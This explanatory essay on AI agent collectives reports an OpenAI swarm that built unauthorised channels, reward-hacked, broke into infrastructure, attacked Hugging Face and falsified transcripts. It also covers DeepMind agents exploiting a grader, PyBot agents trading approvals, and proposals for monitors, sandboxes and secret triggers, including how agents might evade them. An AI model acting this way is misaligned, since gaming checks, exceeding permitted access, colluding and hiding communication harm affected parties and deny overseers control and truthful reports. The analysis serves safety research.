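### Whether training for teamwork carried over

OpenAI trains its leading models to work with a small number of subagents through a collaboration tool. In most training and testing, this tool is off and agents are supposed to work alone. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed training records and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised ways to communicate. It believes this began because the models generalised from settings where collaboration was allowed and useful to settings where it was not.

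The records give some support to this. An agent often first left a note in a shared system as a memory aid or to test the system, and other agents that found the note inferred that other agents were present. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

That pattern would also fit a simpler explanation. If an agent gets an answer from another agent's note and earns a reward for it, training directly strengthens the habit, whether or not the model has ever used the collaboration tool. OpenAI says that training did reinforce the behaviour. It also says that the main model trained while an earlier unauthorised board was in use, so the model may have had practice by July. Generalisation could have started the habit and direct reward could have strengthened it, but the published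 evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, OpenAI could train one version of the model with the collaboration tool and one without it, block every improvised channel during training, and see which version looks for other agents. It has not reported such an experiment.

Wijk and colleagues did not test the hypothesis, because their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They mention one researcher's suggestion that agents may have followed requests from the board because they had been trained to collaborate.

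The agents' teamwork probably would not have led to an attack without two other habits, reward hacking and persistence. In training, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The agents also rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board. Developers want persistence and cooperation in ordinary work, since an agent that stops at the first obstacle or ignores its colleagues isn't much use.

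The most worrying possibility for developers who build collectives is that a model trained for teamwork will look for teammates where nobody intended it to have any. The incident is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The setting clearly made a large difference too. In a test that OpenAI created afterwards, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A deployed group may therefore behave much better than the ExploitGym agents did, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

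People at OpenAI had also seen parts of the problem early. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using an improvised board and decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and later paused some of its training. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A developer that builds a collective itself at least knows where the messages are, which is one argument for giving agents a permitted channel that people can watch.

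### Six days with the records

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their findings changed a lot from one visit to the next. When they wrote their second draft, they had records of only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set. To check how complete the fuller set was, they picked 100 messages at random and were able to match 99 to the agent that likely wrote them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably close to right.

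The explanations of what the agents were doing are less reliable. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The investigators checked what they could by hand and found that these assistants made errors, showed poor judgement and often adopted the point of view of the agents they read about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. They also can't rule out that the model lied to them, though they didn't notice it doing so.

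The attackers had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contain a false record of at least one action. The false records that investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but a careful forgery would be harder to find.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators worked almost entirely on events from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how the models learned this behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what the agents did inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack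 on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how much the wording contributed.

### One swarm or many copies

Cotra, writing for herself rather than METR, thinks the incident is a major warning. In a post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the simpler cheating of six months earlier, not giving a probability. She argues that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. She thinks they will probably be able to do so within six months. Such a group might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more of its work.

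Each step in this argument depends on the one before, and nobody has observed the later ones. The first has some support, because agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research computing on 19 July, after the period that the investigators studied. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting hidden group, though he doubts that one exists. The ExploitGym agents, however, were trying to pass a test and made very little effort to hide from people. That is reassuring about these agents' aims, but much less reassuring about what similar agents could do with a different aim.

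People also disagree about whether "swarm" is the right word. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger compares a swarm of agents to a colony of bees, which he says may be better viewed as "having one single mind". The article says at one point that all 1,200 agents carried out the hack and hid their tracks from human researchers, but later puts the number of attackers at 700.

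The objection to this picture is that the agents were mostly copies of one model, with similar tasks and the same obstacle. If one of them thinks that attacking Hugging Face might help, hundreds of others are likely to think so too, without any shared mind. Some of what looks like group culture may have arisen this way. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used, and about five hours later another agent apparently invented the same thing independently. Agents also duplicated work, overrode one another and pursued their own tasks alongside the common projects. OpenAI says that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

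The agents' similarity can't explain everything. A third agent copied the mailbox idea after seeing an example, so at least one convention spread by contact. Copies working separately would not have divided the attack into lanes, waited for each other's permission or crashed their own runs to inform the rest. "Swarm" is fair if it only means a group that divides work and passes on what it learns, which is roughly how Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, described one to CBS News. The evidence for a single mind with its own purpose is much weaker, and some of it was relayed by AI assistants that may have exaggerated the coordination.

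How a developer should respond depends on why the agents joined the attack. If they joined because other agents told them to, it would help to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised peers, as OpenAI says it is doing. If each copy would have made the same decision anyway, that training would do little, and cutting off messages between agents would slow the next attack without removing its cause. OpenAI would instead have to change how the model responds to a task it can't solve.

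## Two experiments with rules inside an agent group

In July, the OpenAI agents had to improvise their message board, and few objected to what the others did on it. Two later experiments gave agents permitted ways to talk and rules for working together, so they give some idea of whether a collective's members can keep it honest. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of a group in which some agents cheated at mathematics. In November, Hugging Face ran its PyBot experiment, in which agents built a chatbot.

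*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues, describes what happened when DeepMind set out to study collaboration. The researchers ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents shared the same weights and core instructions but had different mathematical personas. According to tbreak, the researchers presented them to one another as peers at a scientific conference. The agents had to prove 71 statements in Lean, the language that OpenAI used to check its Navier–Stokes proof. The statements included easy exercises, classical theorems and open questions.

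The agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system copied it into the library and locked the problem, so only the first agent to submit an accepted proof got credit. The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the grader would detect any attempt to get around it and give no credit.

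### How the cheat spread

For the first 57 minutes the group worked honestly and solved 37 of the problems, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a flaw in the grader that let it turn an open conjecture into a trivially true statement undetected. Other agents came across its fake proofs while looking through the library for good techniques, worked out the method and reused it. Within 27 minutes the grader had marked all 34 remaining problems as solved.

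The proofs Lean accepted here were valid, but they proved the wrong statements, and the rest of the grader failed to catch the substitution. People checking the Navier–Stokes proof had to rule out the same kind of error. A mechanical check protects a large group from its shared mistakes only if it also confirms that the group answered the question it was asked.

The library shared one agent's discovery with all the others, and it would have shared an honest mistake the same way. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how an agent's false claim becomes more dangerous in a group, because other agents can write it down and base decisions on it. The grader had also approved every fake proof in DeepMind's library.

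Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. Exploiters (9%) used the cheat without hesitation, converts (5%) refused at first but cheated later, and whistleblowers (24%) refused and objected. The other 62% never noticed the cheat and kept doing real mathematics until no problems were left. Nearly two thirds of the agents that noticed the cheat objected to it.

The converts' reasoning helps explain why the instructions failed. One treated losing credit as a risk until it saw fake proofs accepted, then decided the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another recorded an ethical dilemma, then cheated faster as the problems ran out. A third tried to beat the cheaters honestly, but started cheating after losing a problem to one of them.

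Locking the problems put the honest agents under heavy pressure. During the 27 minutes, a problem was locked about every 48 seconds, so an agent that needed half an hour for a real proof would probably have finished too late to submit it. If several agents could have earned credit for the same problem, cheating would have hurt the others much less, and some of the converts might have stayed honest. DeepMind's agents were allowed to cooperate, but the scoring also made them compete.

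### Complaints that nobody read

Nobody had asked the agents to police the library. One whistleblower, prover-beta, audited it, told three colleagues that the proofs were fake, filed complaints and began a boycott. Another, prover-rho, ran a private test that confirmed the flaw but refused to exploit the flaw. It posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others asked the organisers to take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some converts, suggested better checks, such as comparing what each proof established with the original statement.

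None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback line that the researchers read only after the run. The agents had no power to delete a fake proof or penalise the agent that submitted it. Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that enough agents recognised the wrong and objected but had no means of acting.

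That seems fair, but a person reading the complaints might still have been too slow, with less than half an hour to notice one, understand the flaw and stop the grader. An automatic response could have been faster. Prover-rho had already reproduced the flaw, so a server could have rerun such a test and paused the grading if the flaw appeared again. A complaint would then have no effect until a machine had confirmed it, which would also reduce the risk of false alarms, a difficulty with rewarding Avalon's agents for reporting. This would not work for a complaint that a plan was unethical, because no test can confirm that.

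The whistleblowers also behaved very differently from Avalon's agents, which almost stopped reporting an attack late in training. Gemini's training was different, and DeepMind's agents had an obvious place to complain, whereas some of the OpenAI agents that considered reporting the July attack saw no way to do so. A reporting line is easy to set up and probably worth having even if most agents never use it, as long as someone or something responds.

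### Permitted channels and hidden ones

Paglieri and colleagues argue that developers should give agents open, monitored channels. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they write that denying agents any legitimate way to talk "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". They think developers must now choose between groups that form by accident, out of sight, and groups that someone has designed with rules in mind, because keeping to a single agent is no longer a real option.

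The July attack is their most obvious example. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes another in his newsletter, *Import AI 472*. Researchers found 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had taken over a German message board to communicate during a web-retrieval task. Both cases show that agents will sometimes create a communication channel when they don't have one. But OpenAI had trained some of its models for teamwork, and agents without that training might be less inclined to seek out other agents.

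DeepMind's experiment can't settle the matter because it had no comparison group without communication channels. The Next Web goes beyond the evidence in claiming that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. Prover-theta found the flaw by itself and could perhaps have worked through the remaining problems alone. But without the library, the other agents that cheated would each have had to find the method on their own, and it is unclear how many would have done so in time.

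We can't tell whether the open channels explain why 14% of agents cheated at DeepMind while more than 90% of active agents joined the July attack, because too many other things differed. OpenAI's agents had spent days on tasks that were probably impossible, while DeepMind's had honestly solved more than half of theirs within an hour. The models were also different. Most of DeepMind's agents never noticed the cheat, so they never had to decide whether to join in.

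The whistleblowers could audit the fake proofs because the system published every accepted proof, whether or not its author wanted that. On an ordinary message board, a cheater can keep quiet. So requiring agents to publish their work might matter more than allowing them to talk. A developer could require publication even in a group whose members can't message each other, and have a few separate agents inspect the results. This would lose some of the benefits of networking but keep much of the ability to audit.

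Agents that only want help with a task have little reason to hide if a good permitted board exists, but an agent that knows the monitors would object to its plan still has a reason to use a secret channel. So developers would have to keep looking for improvised channels after providing official ones.

### Penalties that agents would care about

DeepMind's other proposal draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Paglieri and colleagues treat the library as such a resource, which fake proofs can spoil for everyone. They recommend *graduated sanctions*, penalties that start small and increase with repeated offences, and *collective-choice rules*, which let members help make and change the rules they live under. They consider this more promising than relying on better graders alone, because agents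 search for flaws quickly and persistently, and the people repairing those flaws can't keep up.

In the mathematics group, for example, an agent might lose credit for the problem after its first fake proof, be suspended for ten minutes after a second, and be excluded after a third. The original instructions warned of a penalty that never came. If a small penalty had reliably followed the first fake proof, the converts would have had much less reason to think the warning was a bluff. Avalon's agents also kept contributing to a common pot when their peers could punish those who gave little, though that was a simple game with a clear record of who had contributed.

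Penalties work only on agents with something to lose, and some agents have little. Several of OpenAI's July agents believed that their runs had already failed, so they gave them up for the group. Excluding such an agent would have had little effect on it, and the developer could start another copy with no memory of the penalty. A system of sanctions would have to keep a record across runs, or act on the group's access to files and tools instead of a single agent's score. It would also need reliable identities. In July, agents could post under one another's names, so one could easily have gotten an innocent agent punished.

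Letting the agents vote on the rules creates another problem. In DeepMind's group the whistleblowers outnumbered the cheaters, but both were minorities, so the result of a vote would have depended on the 62% who hadn't noticed anything. Someone would first have had to persuade them to stop working and look at the evidence. If there had been more cheaters, they could have used the vote to silence the whistleblowers.

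Agents can also spend a lot of time on the rules they make for themselves. Researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs asked 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents to build a thriving civilisation in the game Minecraft in three hours. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the colony survived but became bureaucratic. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. This is a small example from a game, but a group that argues over every sanction could easily lose the time it saved by working in parallel.

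### Approvals in the PyBot experiment

In Hugging Face's PyBot experiment, agents worked under rules while building a chatbot. The rules required other agents to approve each change and limited open requests, which are proposed changes waiting for a decision. Over nine days in November 2026, the agents sent about 175,000 messages and got more than 8,500 changes accepted, which is about 20 messages per accepted change and one accepted change roughly every 90 seconds.

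A limit like this addresses a problem Anthropic saw in its game-building groups, where unresolved changes piled up. Once open requests reach the limit, agents must clear an old one before they can propose something new. This pushes them to finish work and look at what others have submitted.

It also gives them a reason to get approvals as quickly as possible, and PyBot's agents traded them. Some simple arithmetic shows why this would be attractive. If at most $K$ requests can be open, and each stays open for an average of $W$ hours, then the group can process no more than

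$$\frac{K}{W}$$

requests an hour. With a limit of 20 and an average wait of half an hour, for example, the most it can process is 40. Writing changes faster doesn't raise that ceiling, but getting them approved sooner does. Two agents that approve each other's work at once both free up space for more.

Two programmers can trade code reviews honestly, each reading the other's work carefully. The trade becomes a problem when they exchange approvals instead, because then neither has a reason to find fault. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025) report observing collusion in groups of AI models, and exchanging approvals without reading the work would be a mild form of it.

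We can estimate the harm from approving work unread with the earlier example of three fallible programmers, where a reviewer that caught half of the errors cut the chance of a faulty program from 27% to 14%. If a third of the approvals come from agents that haven't read the work, reviewers catch only a third of the errors, and the chance rises to about 19%. The record of approvals would look the same in both cases, so the 8,500 accepted changes measure how active PyBot was but not how good the reviews were.

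Delays in the agents' tools, more than the model's speed, set the pace of the work. If an agent spends 10 seconds writing and then 50 seconds waiting for a tool, a model that writes twice as fast shortens the step from 60 seconds to 55, while a tool that responds twice as fast shortens it to 35. A developer would then gain more from faster test machines than from a faster model. Slow tools may also weaken the reviews, since an agent can avoid the wait by approving code without looking at it instead of running it first.

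### Limits that the server enforces

In PyBot, limits that the server enforced held better than limits that appeared only in the agents' instructions. DeepMind's experiment suggests this is partly because agents can see others ignore an instruction without being punished, and each such violation makes the instruction less convincing. When a server refuses requests over the limit, there are no successful violations to copy. An agent also doesn't have to remember the rule after days of work or weigh it against finishing its task.

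Hugging Face had relied on the same principle in an earlier six-day collaboration among more than 100 agents from around the world. The agents exchanged over 1,300 messages, submitted almost 500 solutions and improved the target measure fivefold. The company built the shared workspace to prevent one agent from deleting everyone else's work, whether deliberately or by accident, whereas an instruction not to delete files would not have prevented accidents.

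But a server can only enforce what it can measure. It can count open requests and confirm that a change has an approval, but it can't easily check whether the reviewer read the change. DeepMind's grader was an enforced rule too, and the agents got past it because it checked the wrong thing. A strict rule with a flaw may be worse than a vague instruction, because agents can treat whatever the server accepts as permitted.

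The two methods probably work best on different parts of the problem. The server can prevent deletion, verify identities, publish all the work and limit the queue. It could also choose reviewers at random, so that an agent can't pick a partner to trade with. Agents or people still have to judge whether a change is any good or a plan is decent.

### Reviewers with the same weights

Random assignment would make reviewers independent of the author's interests, but they could still share the author's blind spots. Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink, and a group of copies could produce many honest reviews that add very little.

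DeepMind's results are mildly encouraging on this point. Its agents had identical weights and nearly identical instructions, yet some cheated and others organised a boycott. Copies of a model evidently don't all make the same choice once they have had different experiences. But an agent that looked closely could easily recognise the cheat, and prover-rho could confirm it by running a test. All 100 copies might miss a subtle error in a long proof.

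Using different models as reviewers may help. In another of the Minecraft tests, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents, and a software fault stopped blocks from breaking. The GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared ways around it, while several of the Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. One incident in a game is weak evidence about which model is better, but it illustrates how several copies can reach the same wrong conclusion when a different model would not. A mixed group would have had a better chance of correcting the mistake. A developer with only one model can at least ask reviewers for evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement, such as a failing test.

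Nobody has yet measured how much any of these rules contributes. DeepMind saw the same split between cheats, converts and whistleblowers in independent runs, but did not compare groups with and without sanctions, or with and without locked problems. PyBot had no control group without the approval rule or the limit on requests, so its output doesn't show whether the rules made the chatbot better or only slowed the agents down.

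The stakes were also low, because a fake proof in a test harms nobody outside it and a poor change to an experimental chatbot is easy to undo. At least one of DeepMind's agents, prover-phi, guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test for exploitation and alignment. An agent that suspects a test may object more readily. The whistleblowers also had little to lose by quitting, since the cheats were taking the remaining problems anyway. An agent might find it harder to object if it had to abandon a valuable project or oppose colleagues whose approval it needed for its next change.

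## Proposals to build general capability from many limited systems

DeepMind and Hugging Face both started with capable agents and restrained them with rules. Another approach keeps each agent limited and gets general ability only by combining them. If this worked, networking could be the safer way to build advanced AI, because no single system would have the full range of abilities. The usual alternative is artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one system, which could do any task people routinely do.

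### Services instead of a general agent

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer previously known for his work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he notes that AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can learn to do. As developers automate those tasks, they can produce new AI services faster, until there is a service for almost anything people want done. Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he explains that "comprehensive" in CAIS corresponds to "general" in AGI. The system as a whole is general because it can develop a new service whenever someone needs one.

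Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads a rare type of scan. A general agent would learn to read the scans itself. Under CAIS, one service would collect examples and train a small model, another would test it, and people would decide whether to use it. The finished model could only read that type of scan.

Drexler gives several reasons people could oversee such a system more easily. Developers can restrict the information and resources that enter a service, even if they don't understand what happens inside it. Separate services can compete and check each other's work, and he considers collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt. People can also guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop, so he doesn't expect oversight to slow it down much. One of his examples is a translation system that could know a great deal about the world and outperform any human translator,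 but still only translate.

The July attack on Hugging Face counts against Drexler's confidence that collusion can be avoided, since hundreds of agents cooperated though no one had connected them. But those agents were general models with a wide choice of actions, which is what Drexler wanted to avoid. He described CAIS as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the attack suggests the prescriptive part matters a lot. He also warned that comprehensive services could empower bad actors and make dangerous general agents easier to build.

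### Whether buyers would choose one agent anyway

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how several services could share that work. He also notes that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, it may be more efficient to build them once, in one system.

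Drexler answers that general agents offer "no compelling value", because a collection of services can do the same things. Developments in the last few years support Ngo on this point, because developers have trained broad language models that can translate, write programs and prove theorems with the same weights. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem were 10,000 copies of the most capable model OpenAI had.

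Developers then gave such copies narrow jobs, which looks a little like CAIS. But these copies are limited mostly by their instructions and still have broad abilities. OpenAI had told its ExploitGym agents to use only the specified flaw, and many knowingly ignored this. A service incapable of attacking Hugging Face would have been safer than one that had agreed not to.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes bringing back real limits on what each agent can know, compute, reach or do, and letting agents communicate only through channels that people can inspect. The paper gives the example of an office assistant that can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages anywhere. This combination is dangerous because a malicious web page could instruct the assistant to send the files to a stranger. If three agents each have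 one of these powers and are connected by a checked channel, the page's instructions have to get past the checks before they reach the other agents.

Proponents of this design accept that it gives less general capability for the same amount of computation. They also concede that open-ended research and strategic planning may need generality, and that some useful abilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones. In the Google-led matched tests, teams did much worse than one agent on a strictly ordered planning task, which gives an idea of how much capability might be lost. A buyer with that kind of task has a strong reason to choose the single agent, but an office that mainly wants to keep its files private may not.

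Something also has to combine the systems' work. Ngo worried that a service which assigns tasks to all the others would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, and could use these to pursue its own goals. Hyland and colleagues warn that an orchestrator with unlimited information and authority would recreate a single powerful system. They suggest several orchestrators with narrow mandates that check one another. This would limit the damage any one orchestrator could do, but each additional one adds to the coordination work that already makes many teams slower or worse than one agent.

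### A general intelligence that nobody planned

Drexler described a system that developers might build deliberately. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) are more concerned about one that forms without anyone planning it. Their *patchwork AGI* hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They illustrate it with a group of agents that can produce a financial report together, though none has all the abilities required. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary.

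They expect agents to delegate mainly because it is cheaper. The best models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses often buy something good enough. The idea fits in one line. Suppose a general model would do a job for $g$, a specialist would do it for $s$, and it costs $h$ to find the specialist, brief it and check its work. Delegation saves money when

$$s + h < g.$$

If the general model costs $1.00, the specialist $0.20 and the handoff $0.90, delegating the job costs $1.10, so the general model should keep it. If a common standard for connecting agents cuts the handoff to $0.10, delegating costs $0.30. Delegation then makes sense for this job, and perhaps for thousands of others, even though no model has improved. This is why Tomašev and colleagues think that standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, may matter as much as the abilities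 of individual agents. They expect the network to stay sparse while connecting agents remains expensive. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could become dense faster than anyone builds safeguards.

By the same inequality, the general model beats the specialist again if its price drops to $0.25. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may still be slightly cheaper when the best models become cheap, but a slight saving helps only if it exceeds the cost of the handoff. Cohere's programming teams give their argument some support, since cheap planning agents kept about half of the team's gain at a small fraction of the extra cost. But in that case, one company had chosen the agents and written the software that connected them.

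Access seems a better reason to delegate than price. A bank's agent can see the bank's accounts and a hospital's agent can see its patient records, but improving a general model doesn't give it permission to see either. Agents with different owners would therefore have to deal with one another even if they all ran on the same model.

Such a network might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide range of fields, and for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information over long periods. The change could be gradual or come suddenly with a better orchestrator. People might be part of the network too, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the objectives.

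Only a few tasks in the matched tests, mostly in mathematics and programming, might meet the requirement that members can't do them alone. Individual models are also improving quickly, so one of them might become general before any network does. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could manage software tasks that would take a person under three hours. By May 2026, METR had put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

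### Four layers of safeguards, and a single owner

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence for collectives whose agents have many different owners: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. But the largest known collectives so far have run inside one company, where some of these safeguards work better and others less well.

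The market would operate in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. A closed sandbox protects people best, but its agents can't do much useful work. The researchers therefore prefer a semi-open one, in which monitors watch every channel and people approve outputs before they affect the outside world. They admit that any useful channel is also a possible escape route, and that a group could produce more than people can check. PyBot's agents made an accepted change about every 90 seconds. If each change took a person 15 minutes to check, ten people would have had to check changes at all times. A sole owner can build a sandbox more easily because it controls all the machines, but OpenAI's agents got out in July even though it controlled its machines.

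Each agent, and any agent it created, would have a cryptographic identity traceable to a legally identified owner. When all the agents have one owner, responsibility is clear, but the owner still needs to know which agent did what. This safeguard would have been useful even inside OpenAI, where in July agents could post under each other's names.

Reputation depends more on having several owners. An agent that broke the rules would lose access to the market, and before taking on important work it would deposit a bond that it could forfeit. Suppose an agent could gain $G$ by cheating, overseers catch cheats with probability $p$, and a cheat that they catch gains nothing and loses its bond $B$. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

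$$B > \frac{1-p}{p}\,G.$$

To deter cheating that would gain $100, a bond must exceed $400 if overseers catch one cheat in five, and $4,900 if they catch one in fifty. When one company owns every agent, a forfeited bond only moves from one of its accounts to another, unless the money goes to an outside victim. Reputation also means less among copies. If one copy cheats, the owner has reason to distrust all of them, and can replace the guilty copy with another that has the same tendencies.

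Fees would discourage agents from burdening others. In the researchers' example, an agent adding text to a shared database would pay a high fee if the text was 95% redundant and a low fee if it was new and verifiable. Inside one company, a quota of tokens or messages could serve the same purpose. The researchers also worry that careful agents will lose business because safety checks take time and computation, so they suggest certificates that let safe agents charge more. If one company owns all the agents, they don't compete with each other for business, but the company may still cut safety checks to keep up with other companies.

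For auditing, the market would keep a ledger that agents can add to but not alter. Each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. A company that kept its own ledger could replace the whole chain, so someone outside the company should hold a copy. The ledger also wouldn't detect an entry that was false from the start. The July agents falsified some of their records, which is a good reason to have the infrastructure, rather than the agents, write the ledger.

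Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the agents when something unusual happened, such as a sudden jump in success rates. In DeepMind's mathematics experiment, the group's pace almost doubled once the cheating started, even though the agents had been unable to solve the remaining problems until then. A breaker might have helped by pausing the grading while someone looked at the proofs. This safeguard suits a sole owner well, as does giving each agent only the tools and data its role needs.

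The second layer sets standards for individual agents, which should resist manipulation, act in line with human intentions and stop on command. Stopping an agent must also stop any work it has handed to others. In July, work on the message board continued after the agent that started it had stopped. A single owner can apply the same standards to all its agents, but copies of the same agent will share any fault the tests miss. Agents that pass the tests alone may also behave worse together, as when a team planned a predatory lending campaign that a single agent had refused to design.

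Monitors would look for collusion, concentrations of power and new abilities. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers secret and change them, because agents may learn to stay just below a known limit. The triggers might not stay secret, since some of the July agents gave up their own runs to find out how the scorer worked. Tomašev and colleagues also want several independent overseers with the power to intervene. A sole owner sees more than any outsider, but it employs the monitors and bears the cost of every pause. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after they first found agents using an improvised board.

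The outer layer consists of liability, insurance, international standards and limits on how much computing power one party can gather. A sole owner is easy to hold responsible, but limits on concentration within the market do nothing when one party already owns all of it. Whoever runs the identity register and the emergency stop could also abuse them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people or the patchwork itself might capture these controls, but a sole owner would have them from the start.

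Several safeguards protect much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If four safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous events independently, all four miss only $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. But if their owner, under pressure, switches off all four in 5% of cases, the share that gets through rises to about 5%, roughly 30 times as much. These numbers are invented, but a company running its own collective probably needs at least one safeguard it can't switch off.

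### Roles, courts and collective stupidity

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a Google research team, propose institutions other than markets in their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system as a whole worked.

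They think developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They doubt that the usual way to align a model with human wishes, in which people rate its answers, can scale to billions of agents, and they compare it to a parent correcting a child. A court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They would define similar roles for agents and have AI systems check each other. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system for bias, while people held some of the other roles.

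The proposal depends on the people or agents in different roles having some independence, which copies of one model may lack if they serve as judge and both attorneys. Each agent must also have nothing to gain by neglecting its role. PyBot's reviewers had a clear role but still traded approvals.

The essay's main evidence comes from single models. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate in their reasoning, with one line of thought questioning another, and that encouraging this made them more accurate. This supports the idea that argument improves reasoning, but it gives little reason to network many models if one model can argue with itself.

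Petter Holme, a network scientist, replied to Evans and his colleagues in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He argues that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and points to the diminishing returns of academic science. He suggests that collective intelligence may have outweighed collective stupidity long enough to bring humanity to its present state of knowledge, and that the two may now balance. If so, agents trained on that knowledge might not get much further either. He doesn't claim to know, and thinks researchers should stop relying on analogies with human society, including his own, and find out before going ahead. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a vested interest in them.

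Holme is right that the analogy can't settle the matter, and some direct tests now exist. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, small teams usually beat separate agents and also beat one very large team, so the results partly support each side.

### When a group counts as one agent

The central objection to all these proposals is that limited parts could form a *collective agent*, a group whose behaviour is best explained by goals of its own. Then it would not be enough to keep each member harmless. Drexler argued that a system of services isn't equivalent to a single agent with a goal, but wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study. Ngo describes how a collective agent might form in a company. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of one AI or the work of another, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems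 then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

To find out whether a group has become an agent, one needs a definition that doesn't depend on impressions. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply one based on prediction. They compare a detailed model of all the members with a simple model that treats the group as one decision-maker pursuing a goal. The group counts as an agent if the simple model predicts its behaviour correctly, including after someone changes the situation. In simplified notation, every change $y$ that the comparison covers must satisfy

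$$P_{\text{members}}\big(\tau(V);\, y\big) = P_{\text{group}}\big(V^{*};\, \omega(y)\big).$$

On the left, $V$ is what the members do, and $\tau$ translates it into the terms of the simple model. On the right, $V^{*}$ is what the simple model predicts after $\omega$ translates the change into those same terms. Each side covers every stable pattern of behaviour that its model allows.

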